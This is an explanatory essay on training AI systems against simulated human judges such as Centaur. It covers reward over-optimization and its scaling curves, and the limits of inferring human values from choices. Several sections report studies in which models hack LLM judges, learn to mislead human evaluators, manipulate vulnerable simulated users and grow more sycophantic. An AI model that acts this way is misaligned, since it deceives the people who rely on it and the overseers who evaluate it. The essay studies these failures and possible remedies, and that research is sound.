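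In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result for errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the outputs with the most extreme scores are on average no better than outputs chosen at random. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, quality keeps rising with the score. The researchers tested two reward models, which appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

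They also note that a score with fixed limits prevents the worst case. A simulated judge's predicted probability of approval has such limits, but the judge would still rank a misleading reply with 95% predicted approval above an honest one with 80%.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization without paying for human ratings. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models, and they then optimized a language model against those. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the curve was:

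gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected outputs are from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results.

Random error of the kind in the first example only slows the gains, so it cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores were less reliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar set-up with newer models and proposes a different formula, so the exact shape of the curve is not settled.

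### What later experiments found

The same pattern appears when LLM judges provide the reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that could not see the right answers. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. Yet the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

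Direct rewards for correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller model no clear gain. The judges are therefore a convincing explanation only for the larger model's lack of progress. More accurate judges were fooled less often. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found over-optimization in a much more capable model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a weaker model as judge. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept accuracy from collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers instead. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic learned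 to exploit the judge too. They tested only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake.

Simulated users and audiences can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that in simulated sales, elections and social media, better performance consistently went with more misaligned behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models learned to manipulate simulated users even when only 2% were vulnerable. The models behaved appropriately with the rest, which made the problem harder to detect. A realistic panel of simulated judges would also include vulnerable people, so the variety that helps in planning a study could become a weakness in training.

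### Why a more faithful judge may not help

A simulated judge's score can be wrong because the model mispredicts people or because the people themselves are mistaken. A more faithful model reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of patients would approve the chatbot's clear but wrong claim that they are 95% likely to be ill, and 60% would approve a correct but more complicated reply. A perfectly faithful judge would score the wrong reply higher.

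Training can turn a mild human bias into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The paper models training as multiplying the probability of each reply by *e* raised to β times its reward, where β is the strength of optimization, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

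Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. If the replies differ in no other way, training the chatbot against a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will multiply the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The chatbot will then agree 56% of the time when β is 4, and 94% when β is 10. Training against a less faithful judge that predicted an even split would not increase sycophancy.

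Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the closest test with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a model to write programs and rewarded each program that passed two simple tests, similar to those that human evaluators wrote for themselves. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better (correlation 0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

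After training, approval by real evaluators rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they had ten minutes per program and earned more for correct verdicts. Only ten students judged the programs, but a question-answering experiment with 35 other evaluators gave similar results. In that experiment, the reward came from a model trained to imitate human evaluations, and evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%.

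Wen and colleagues point out that misleading people does more harm than misleading an automatic judge. In this respect, a judge that faithfully reproduces human errors is a riskier training target than one with obvious flaws of its own. People can recognize and reject a bad output that exploits a quirk of the judge, but one that exploits an error they share with the judge may pass human review as well.

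A study that used a language model in place of people shows how such errors can carry over. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate this model, which they treated as the gold judge. Two of the smaller judges agreed with it almost equally well on ordinary outputs (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that agreement did not predict how systems trained against them would behave. One had learned only from the gold judge's scores, and systems trained against it scored highly with that smaller judge but not with the gold judge. The other had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and systems trained against it scored highly with both. When the researchers read the outputs of one such system, however, they found that it had learned to mislead both judges.

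These problems also affect ordinary training on human feedback, but a simulated judge could make them worse because it is cheap enough to use far more often. Judging 100 candidate replies to each of 10,000 questions takes a million verdicts, which few developers could afford to buy from people.

### Fresh human checks

One remedy is to update the judge during training with new human ratings, which helps with outputs unlike those in the judge's original data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, improves the gold score in proportion to the logarithm of *k*. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

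New ratings from the same kind of rater would not correct mistakes those raters share. In the programming experiment, the training made the human checks on it less reliable. Checkers need some advantage over the original raters, such as more time, more expertise or access to the right answers.

A developer could use even a small set of trusted checks to decide when to stop training. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy without a critic peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the fall was detectable only by comparison with the correct answers. Checking 200 random outputs would measure an accuracy of 75% to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline.

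An average can also hide a serious failure in one category. Yue and Vance (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that never appeared in training. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Former states accounted for 17 of the 750 training questions, so a random check of 200 similar questions would include only four or five about them.

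The same study found that a judge's errors about individual answers mostly did not affect answers to new questions. If this also holds for simulated human judges, developers should worry most about biases that affect a whole type of answer, as people's shared biases often do.

### Using several judges

In the best-of-100 example, averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors would raise the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.3. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found among language models, it would rise only to 2.0.

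When Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five, the vote still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers. The trained models refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Several faithful models of human judgment would share people's common errors by design, even if they were built on very different language models.

Varying a simulator's behavior may still help keep AI systems from adapting to its quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes AI agents that adapted to a predictable simulated user and became worse at the actual task. Agents trained with a more varied simulated user did not show the same decline.

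### Subtracting the predicted error

Since a model of human cognition is meant to predict people's mistakes, a developer might try to subtract those mistakes from the reward. The predicted error would be the chance that people approve a reply minus the chance that it is correct, so subtracting it from predicted approval leaves only the chance that the reply is correct. A developer who could estimate that chance reliably could use it as the reward without the human model.

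A narrower penalty can work without a full answer key, but the developer has to know which behaviour to penalize and be able to detect it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, it would lower the reward for agreeing replies by about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), which would keep the rate of agreement at 20%.

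A simulated judge could help set the size of such penalties, for instance by predicting how much a change of wording alone affects approval, as in the proposal to warn human judges about bias. However, the AI system would then be trained on the penalty too. Further training would favour answers that exploit human errors the simulated judge failed to predict, and the developer would need trusted checks to find those errors.

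### Keeping the judge out of training

A developer could also use the simulated judge only to evaluate finished systems. This removes the direct incentive to exploit the judge, but if the developer tests 100 versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high. The developer should therefore measure the chosen version again with evidence that wasn't used to choose it.

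A separate judge can also share weaknesses with the one used in training. Liu and colleagues trained one system against a small judge, and it beat a baseline about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. Similarly, a system trained on human feedback may already exploit human errors, and a faithful simulated judge would approve its misleading answers for the same reasons people do.

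That approval is useful if the developer wants to know whether people would be misled and has the correct answers for comparison. A rise in predicted approval without a rise in correctness would then be a warning. Researchers could test whether Centaur can provide this warning by giving it the programs written before and after training in the programming experiment and having it predict the evaluators' verdicts. To pass, Centaur should predict the 14-point rise in approval and assign the extra approvals to the incorrect programs that people actually accepted.

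## Does predicting people's choices represent their values?

Developers usually collect human judgments to build AI systems that serve people well. A simulated judge that predicted every human verdict correctly would show them what people choose. Whether that is enough for this purpose depends on how closely people's choices match their values, and on whose choices the model learned from.

### Four things a judge might report

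Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of her business plan, and a rater compares two replies. One praises the plan, and the other points out that the business would lose money on every sale. A judge that stands in for the rater could report any of four things, and the answers may all differ.

| What the judge reports | Possible answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What the rater picks | The flattering reply, because it is pleasant to read |
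| What she would pick after reflection | The critical reply, once she imagines running the business |
| What she thinks is right | Chatbots should tell the truth even when it hurts |
| What a group would agree on | The chatbot should ask how frank the user wants it to be |

Reflection does not always lead to a stable answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle in which many people's choices between gambles break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values.

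The reply a group would agree on can also differ from the one that gets the most votes. If 60% of people prefer praise and 40% prefer criticism, praise wins the vote. But a reply that starts with the plan's strengths and then explains the loss might be everyone's second choice, and the one they would settle on after a discussion. A record of first choices would show no support for it.

Psych-101, Centaur's training data, mainly records people's choices. It also contains answers to memory tests and probability estimates, but these show what people remember or believe, not what they value. In many tasks, the instructions also give participants a goal. The example prompts that Binz and colleagues published include "Your goal is to maximize your bonus" and an instruction to choose the slot machine that gives the most points. Choices made under such instructions show how people pursue a goal someone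 else set.

The data contain little about how people reconsider their goals, respond to moral dilemmas or reach agreement in groups. In the 79 lottery-sampling experiments, participants could take as much time as they wanted, but they used it to learn about payouts, not to reconsider their goals. Binz and colleagues kept moral dilemmas out of the training data. Each document covers one person's session, so none shows a group working towards agreement.

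A developer could still ask about these things in a prompt, for example by telling the simulated rater to choose the reply she thinks is right. Centaur would then predict which key she would press, though its training gives it little basis for that prediction. The prediction would still be about her answer, which may not match her values.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Even perfect predictions would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out her goals. They describe the person with two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, π, the full list of what she does:

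*p*(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to find the planner *p* and the reward function R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner.

In the simplest case, opposite values lead to identical choices. A rater who always picks the flattering reply might value flattery and always choose what she values most, or she might dislike flattery and always choose what she values least.

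| Explanation | Value of flattering reply | Value of critical reply | Rule | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuer of flattery | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Flattering |
| Perfect avoider of the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Flattering |

The second person has the opposite values and the opposite way of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. Any explanation of behaviour can be reversed in this way. If a planner *p* and a reward function R fit the behaviour, then so do −*p* and −R, where −*p* is a planner that treats every reward as its negative. Further observation cannot distinguish the two people, because they would make the same choices in every experiment. Adding experiments to Psych-101 would therefore improve predictions without showing what the participants value.

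Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the avoider, even though a person who always does the worst thing by her own standards sounds absurd. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Reversing two signs in a program for the pursuer gives a program for the avoider, so the two are about equally long, and which is slightly shorter can depend on the programming language.

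Favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour may even lead to the wrong one. A very short explanation is that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. A program for it needs only a list of her behaviour and a line that assigns 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other action. A sensible explanation needs more detail. It might include that the rater values honest criticism but that flattery sways her when she is in a hurry, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of people's values would have to separate this effect from their real interest in the goods, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

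They prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest available, given a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, citing the variety of human biases, the disagreement between cultures about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple method for working out people's goals. The proven result is a problem even without the conjecture, because if a simplicity rule rates the pursuer and the avoider about equally, a developer cannot use it to decide which one to serve.

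A developer who uses predicted approval as a measure of value adopts the short explanation, perhaps without noticing, and assumes that people value whatever they choose. This treats every mistake as a preference. A patient who approved the chatbot's false claim that she was 95% likely to be ill would count as wanting that claim. The assumption also makes manipulation impossible to define. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards, but people can't do that if their standards are whatever they choose.

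### Modest assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer people's values from their behaviour. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. For example, someone who watches a chess player lose does not conclude that he wanted to lose. The player's behaviour alone cannot rule that out, so people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. They offer this as a direction for research, not as a result.

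One possible assumption is that people choose better with more time and information. Suppose the rater picks flattery when she has ten seconds, but criticism when she has an hour and the company's accounts. Under this assumption, she values criticism and her ten-second choices are mistakes. The assumption is plausible, but the data do not prove it, because someone who values flattery and chooses worse the longer she thinks would make the same choices.

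*Human irrationality* (2021) is more optimistic. It finds that treating people as rational can give worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behaviour altogether, but that a correct model of their errors can reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour would. For example, a perfectly rational rater always picks the reply she values more, even if the difference is tiny, so her choices never show how large the difference is. Suppose instead that her chance of picking a reply is proportional to *e* raised to its value. The difference in value is then 0.41 if she picks one reply 60% of the time, and 2.94 if she picks it 95% of the time.

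This benefit depends on a correct model of the errors. If the rater picks flattery 95% of the time because it biases her judgment, the same formula will overestimate how much she values it. Lang and Forré's models of what evaluators believe likewise correct only the errors that the developer has described accurately.

The tasks in Psych-101 might help researchers build such a model. When the instructions set the goal, researchers know roughly what participants were trying to achieve, so they can treat R as known and study *p*. They could then use what they learn about people's errors to interpret choices in tasks where R is unknown. This would also assume that participants adopt the goal they are given and that they make the same kinds of mistake when they judge AI output.

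Both assumptions could fail. The participant who took a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4 gave up 0.2 points on average. That was a small mistake if she wanted the largest expected bonus, as the instructions imply, but it may have been the right choice if she also valued certainty. Centaur can predict the choice without distinguishing between these explanations. Such a prediction is enough for a trial run of a debate study, but not for deciding what an AI system should aim at.

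### Evidence from moral dilemmas

Predicting moral judgments comes closer to representing people's values than predicting choices between slot machines. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot save everyone. Centaur predicted people's decisions significantly better than Llama did (*t* = −103.54, *p* ≤ 0.0001).

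The paper gives this comparison as a test statistic and shows the scores only in a chart. If Binz and colleagues used the same type of test here as for their logic questions, the statistic corresponds to about 90,700 decisions and a lead of 0.49 standard deviations. That would be more than twice Centaur's lead on the logic questions (0.23) or on familiar experiments (0.20). Centaur's lead over Llama is good evidence that training on choices without moral content can improve predictions of moral ones, but it does not show how often Centaur was right.

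The Moral Machine also records quick choices between two outcomes. These choices are about what is right, so they are closer to moral views than anything in Psych-101. But a forced choice does not show whether the person would defend it later or thinks both outcomes are wrong.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a harder problem. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes only a single letter. For example, cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him", and setting traps for stray cats became setting them for rats.

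The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models, including Centaur and Llama, received the same instructions along with some example ratings, and rated each scenario ten times. The table shows the correlation between each model's average ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect.

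| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the original scenarios include no borderline cases. People gave each one an average rating below −1.9 or above 2.3. A judge that gave one fixed rating to all the good scenarios and another to all the bad ones would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people. Earlier claims that language models match human moral judgment were based on scenarios from the same collection.

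The correlation of 0.61 overstates how well Centaur predicted the effect of rewording the scenarios. Centaur's ratings of the original scenarios already had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, because some rewordings changed people's opinions only a little. Giving Centaur the new wording raised the correlation by just 0.05. On average, Centaur changed its ratings a little over half as much as people did, but often not for the scenarios where people changed theirs.

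Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning. The evidence is clearest for the two GPT models. Centaur's old and new ratings correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another test did find a significant difference between Centaur and people in the relationship between old and new ratings (*p* = 0.003).

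With only 30 scenarios, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.80, so Centaur's small deficit to Llama is weak evidence of a real difference. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog, and people's ratings of these may reflect puzzlement as much as moral opinion. The description of the method does not mention the double angle brackets that Centaur's developers recommend, so the prompts may have lacked them, which could have put Centaur at a disadvantage.

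Small changes in wording are a realistic test of simulated judges for AI oversight, because one wrong character can make a program unsafe, and a summary that drops the word "not" from a claim in its source reverses that claim. A simulated judge that gave nearly the same verdict on the correct and incorrect versions would fail to predict which errors people notice.

The two studies can be reconciled because they used different measures. The Moral Machine test scored the probabilities that Centaur gave to individual decisions, so a good estimate of how much people vary would improve its score. Schröder and colleagues compared average ratings, where such an estimate helps little. Training on Psych-101 may therefore have improved Centaur's estimates of how consistently people choose without improving its ability to judge what makes an action wrong. Testing this would require scoring Centaur with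 both kinds of measure on the same scenarios.

### Whose choices the model learned

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has a strong bias towards people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. It includes some cross-cultural data, such as an international study of choices between money now and money later, but this is a small part of the dataset. Psych-101 also has little information about individuals. The researchers would like future versions to include each participant's age, personality traits and socioeconomic status, so that a model could learn how these relate to behaviour.

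A developer might try to fill the gap by telling a general language model whom to imitate. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 people in the United States and four language models from 2023. For each of 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, they compared a model's answers with those of group members and those of outsiders imitating them.

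On questions about what life is like for a group, the models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. The researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six similarity measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision, and 16 for a non-binary person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' resemblance to outsiders to their training text, which often describes a group but rarely identifies its author as a member.

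This effect did not appear when the task was to annotate text, such as judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. That is reassuring for routine grading of AI output, which seems closer to annotating text than to describing one's own life. The results are less reassuring for disputed topics. On questions about people's opinions, including immigration, the models were still closer to outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for four identities: non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z.

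The explanation applies less clearly to models trained on human responses. Each response in Psych-101 comes from the participant herself, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link answers to respondents' identities. Socrates is one such model, trained on survey answers with demographic details attached. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with insiders and outsiders to learn whether Socrates avoids the problem.

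### How the likeliest answer erases a minority

Wang and colleagues also report that the models make members of a group sound more alike than they are. They attribute this to standard training, which rewards a model for producing the more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers.

Suppose 60% of people consider a reply about immigration fair and 40% consider it unfair. A model that predicted everyone would consider it fair would score worse in training than one that predicted the true split, because the usual training loss, which Centaur's developers also used, penalizes overconfidence.

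The minority can still disappear when the developer turns probabilities into verdicts. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that a rater will call the reply fair. If each of 100 simulated raters returns the most likely answer, all 100 will call it fair, and a reward model trained on those verdicts will not reflect any objections. Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities would instead produce about 60 verdicts of fair and 40 of unfair. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, making the models' answers more random reduced flattening but did not remove it, which suggests that the method of choosing an answer is only part of the cause.

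Random draws can reproduce the share of people who object to each reply without showing that the same people object each time. Suppose the same 40% of people object to two different replies and the other 60% object to neither. Separate draws for each reply would produce 16% who object to both, 48% who object to one and 36% who object to neither. A large group's consistent complaint would then look like scattered disagreement. To avoid this, the developer would have to simulate one person at a time and keep that person's earlier answers in the prompt. Centaur's format allows this, but its results have been mixed when it runs on its own.

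A model can also get the overall split right while attributing views to the wrong people. If most of the objectors come from one small community, a developer who has only the 40% figure cannot know whom to consult.

Schröder and colleagues' results include an extreme case of a model failing to reproduce people's disagreement. People disagreed sharply about whether it is ethical to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners. Their ratings averaged −1.35, with a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale where the largest possible standard deviation is about 4. Ten ratings from GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.81, close to the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The model's ratings did not match the typical opinion or reflect how controversial the question was.

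### Are human raters more representative?

The people whom a simulated judge would replace are often few and unrepresentative of those an AI system might affect, too. Ten students judged the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues used 106 British freelancers. A company that replaced such a panel with a model trained on the choices of 60,000 people might get a broader range of views, even if most of them live in rich Western countries.

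Ordinary recruitment also yields very few participants from small demographic groups. Schröder and colleagues' 374 participants included 15 Asian people and one person of Middle Eastern or North African descent. If half of the Asian participants rated each version, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.2 (typical for the new scenarios), their average for a scenario would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. That is too imprecise to show whether they differed from other participants.

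A model with good demographic data could do better by combining information across people. It might learn how age, income and religion each relate to a judgment, then estimate the view of a group that has few members in any single study. This is one of the strongest arguments for simulated judges, but the evidence for it is weak so far. In the tests on Psych-201, descriptions of participants barely changed the predictions, at least when the model also had each person's earlier answers.

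The model would still need data from the groups whose verdicts it predicts. If older rural voters in one country are absent from the training data, their predicted verdict is a guess based on people who resemble them in other ways. The guess might be good, but the developer could check it only by asking some of them. With a limited budget, it would be sensible to recruit people from the groups with the least data instead of more of the people who are easiest to reach.

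Simulation can also protect raters. Wang and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer simulation when the work would expose people to distressing material, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the aim is to supplement human participants. For example, if a model handled the obvious cases when checking whether an AI system produces abuse or graphic violence, people would have to read less of it.

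### Can a prediction carry a person's authority?

Even an accurate and representative prediction may lack the authority of a real verdict. Wang and colleagues discuss this as the problem of speaking for others. Carers and relatives speaking for autistic people have often asked for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. The substitutes got things wrong in both cases, but Wang and colleagues also object to the exclusion itself, because people's experience gives them a special authority to describe their own lives.

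How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. If a developer wants to know whether readers can follow an explanation, a rater's verdict is evidence about those readers. An accurate prediction of the verdict is evidence of the same fact, so the developer loses little by using it instead.

A verdict can also be a decision that belongs to the person who makes it, such as a vote or a patient's consent to surgery. An opinion poll that predicted every vote correctly would not make the election unnecessary, because voters have a right to decide and may change their minds until they do. Similarly, if a company promises that the public will help decide how its chatbot handles abortion or immigration, it does not keep that promise by predicting people's answers, however accurately.

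Good reasoning does not give a system this authority either. Schröder and colleagues describe a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Such a system might give useful advice, but these ratings do not mean that anyone has agreed to let it decide for them.

A developer could reply that paid raters have no mandate from the public. They follow the company's instructions, and the company decides how to use their answers. In most AI development, raters' judgments serve as evidence, so replacing some of those judgments with predictions takes no decision away from anyone. This reply is largely right, so the objection applies only where people were supposed to have a say.

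Yet even raters without a mandate can do things that a simulated judge cannot do for them. They can refuse a task, complain that both replies are unacceptable, or point out a problem the developer had not thought to ask about. Centaur predicts which of the available keys a person will press, so its output cannot include an objection to the question unless the developer has provided a key for one.

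Predictions could have a limited role even in decisions that belong to the people affected. A developer could use them to draft a policy, then show those people the draft and the verdicts the model predicted for them. Someone who read that she would probably approve of flattery could reply that she might choose that response in an experiment but would not want a chatbot to act on it. Her correction would provide evidence of her considered view, which Psych-101 lacks, and she would make the final decision.
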